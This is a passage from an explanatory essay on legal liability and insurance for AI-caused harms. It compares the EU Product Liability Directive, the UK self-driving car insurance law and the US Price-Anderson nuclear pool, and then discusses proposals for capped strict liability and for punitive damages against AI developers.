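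The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is clearer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data without showing that the producer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Producers can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

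But only people can claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It would help the pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, but not a company in Hugging Face's position or the sellers in the price-fixing example, who would have to use competition law. It also exempts volunteers who publish free software outside any business, which leaves some victims without a defendant. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

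### Combining insurance with law

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car that is driving itself causes an accident, its insurer must pay the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Much as with a credit card, the victim is paid before the companies argue over who bears the loss. This works for victims who have no contract with the owner or insurer because the law requires vehicle owners to buy insurance and insurers to pay.

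Car accidents are frequent and mostly separate, so ordinary insurers can cover them. Nuclear power is the closer comparison for an AI disaster. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate maximum |
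|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, up to $166 million per reactor | $15.8 billion |
| Beyond both | Congress must decide what to do | No fixed amount |

The second layer, which reactor operators fund jointly, costs them little until an accident happens. After a $2 billion accident, the first insurer would pay $500 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, operators would then owe about $15.8 million per reactor towards the other $1.5 billion. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, and each has to show in advance that it could pay that much.

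The statute does several things a private pool couldn't. An operator needs the cover to get a licence, so none can save money by going without it. Lawsuits go to federal court, and operators give up many of their usual defences after a serious release of radiation. The cover also pays out when a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake.

Sharing liability gives nuclear operators a reason to support inspections of one another's plants, since each might owe $166 million for an accident at somebody else's reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers eventually paid about $71 million, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and rate their safety. The accident itself and government pressure probably did more to prompt this than the insurance pool did.

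Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting this model to AI. It argues that developers of the most advanced AI models should be liable for the worst incidents whether or not they were careless, that their liability should be capped, and that they should have to insure against it.

The idea fits AI developers imperfectly. If only six developers joined, the same $2 billion accident would cost each of them $250 million after the first layer. The largest could pay that, but a smaller one might fail, so contributions would have to depend on something like revenue or computing power. AI models are also harder to count than reactors, because a company can copy one onto thousands of machines. And accidents rarely happen at two reactors at once, whereas several developers' models might share a weakness. The companies meant to contribute to the pool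 could then face claims of their own.

The limit is the most controversial part. It makes insurance possible, because no insurer will promise an unlimited sum. But once losses pass $16.3 billion, nuclear operators have no more money at stake under the scheme, which recreates Shavell's problem at a higher level of losses. Defenders of the limit argue that few companies could pay much more than that, and that victims are better off with a guaranteed $16.3 billion than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt firm.

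In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should address losses too large for anyone to pay by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a careless way of testing agents has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a $5 million break-in, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, it would escape the other $80 billion, which is an expected loss of $8 million a year. Adding $80 million to the damages for each break-in would make up the difference.

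American courts would resist an award like that. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual harm, and $80 million is 16 times $5 million. States also usually require conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, a requirement Weil would relax. Courts generally award punitive damages only to someone who has proved a loss of their own, and neither California nor LASST is claiming damages for the Hugging Face break-in. A court could consider punitive damages for it only if Hugging Face or another victim sued.
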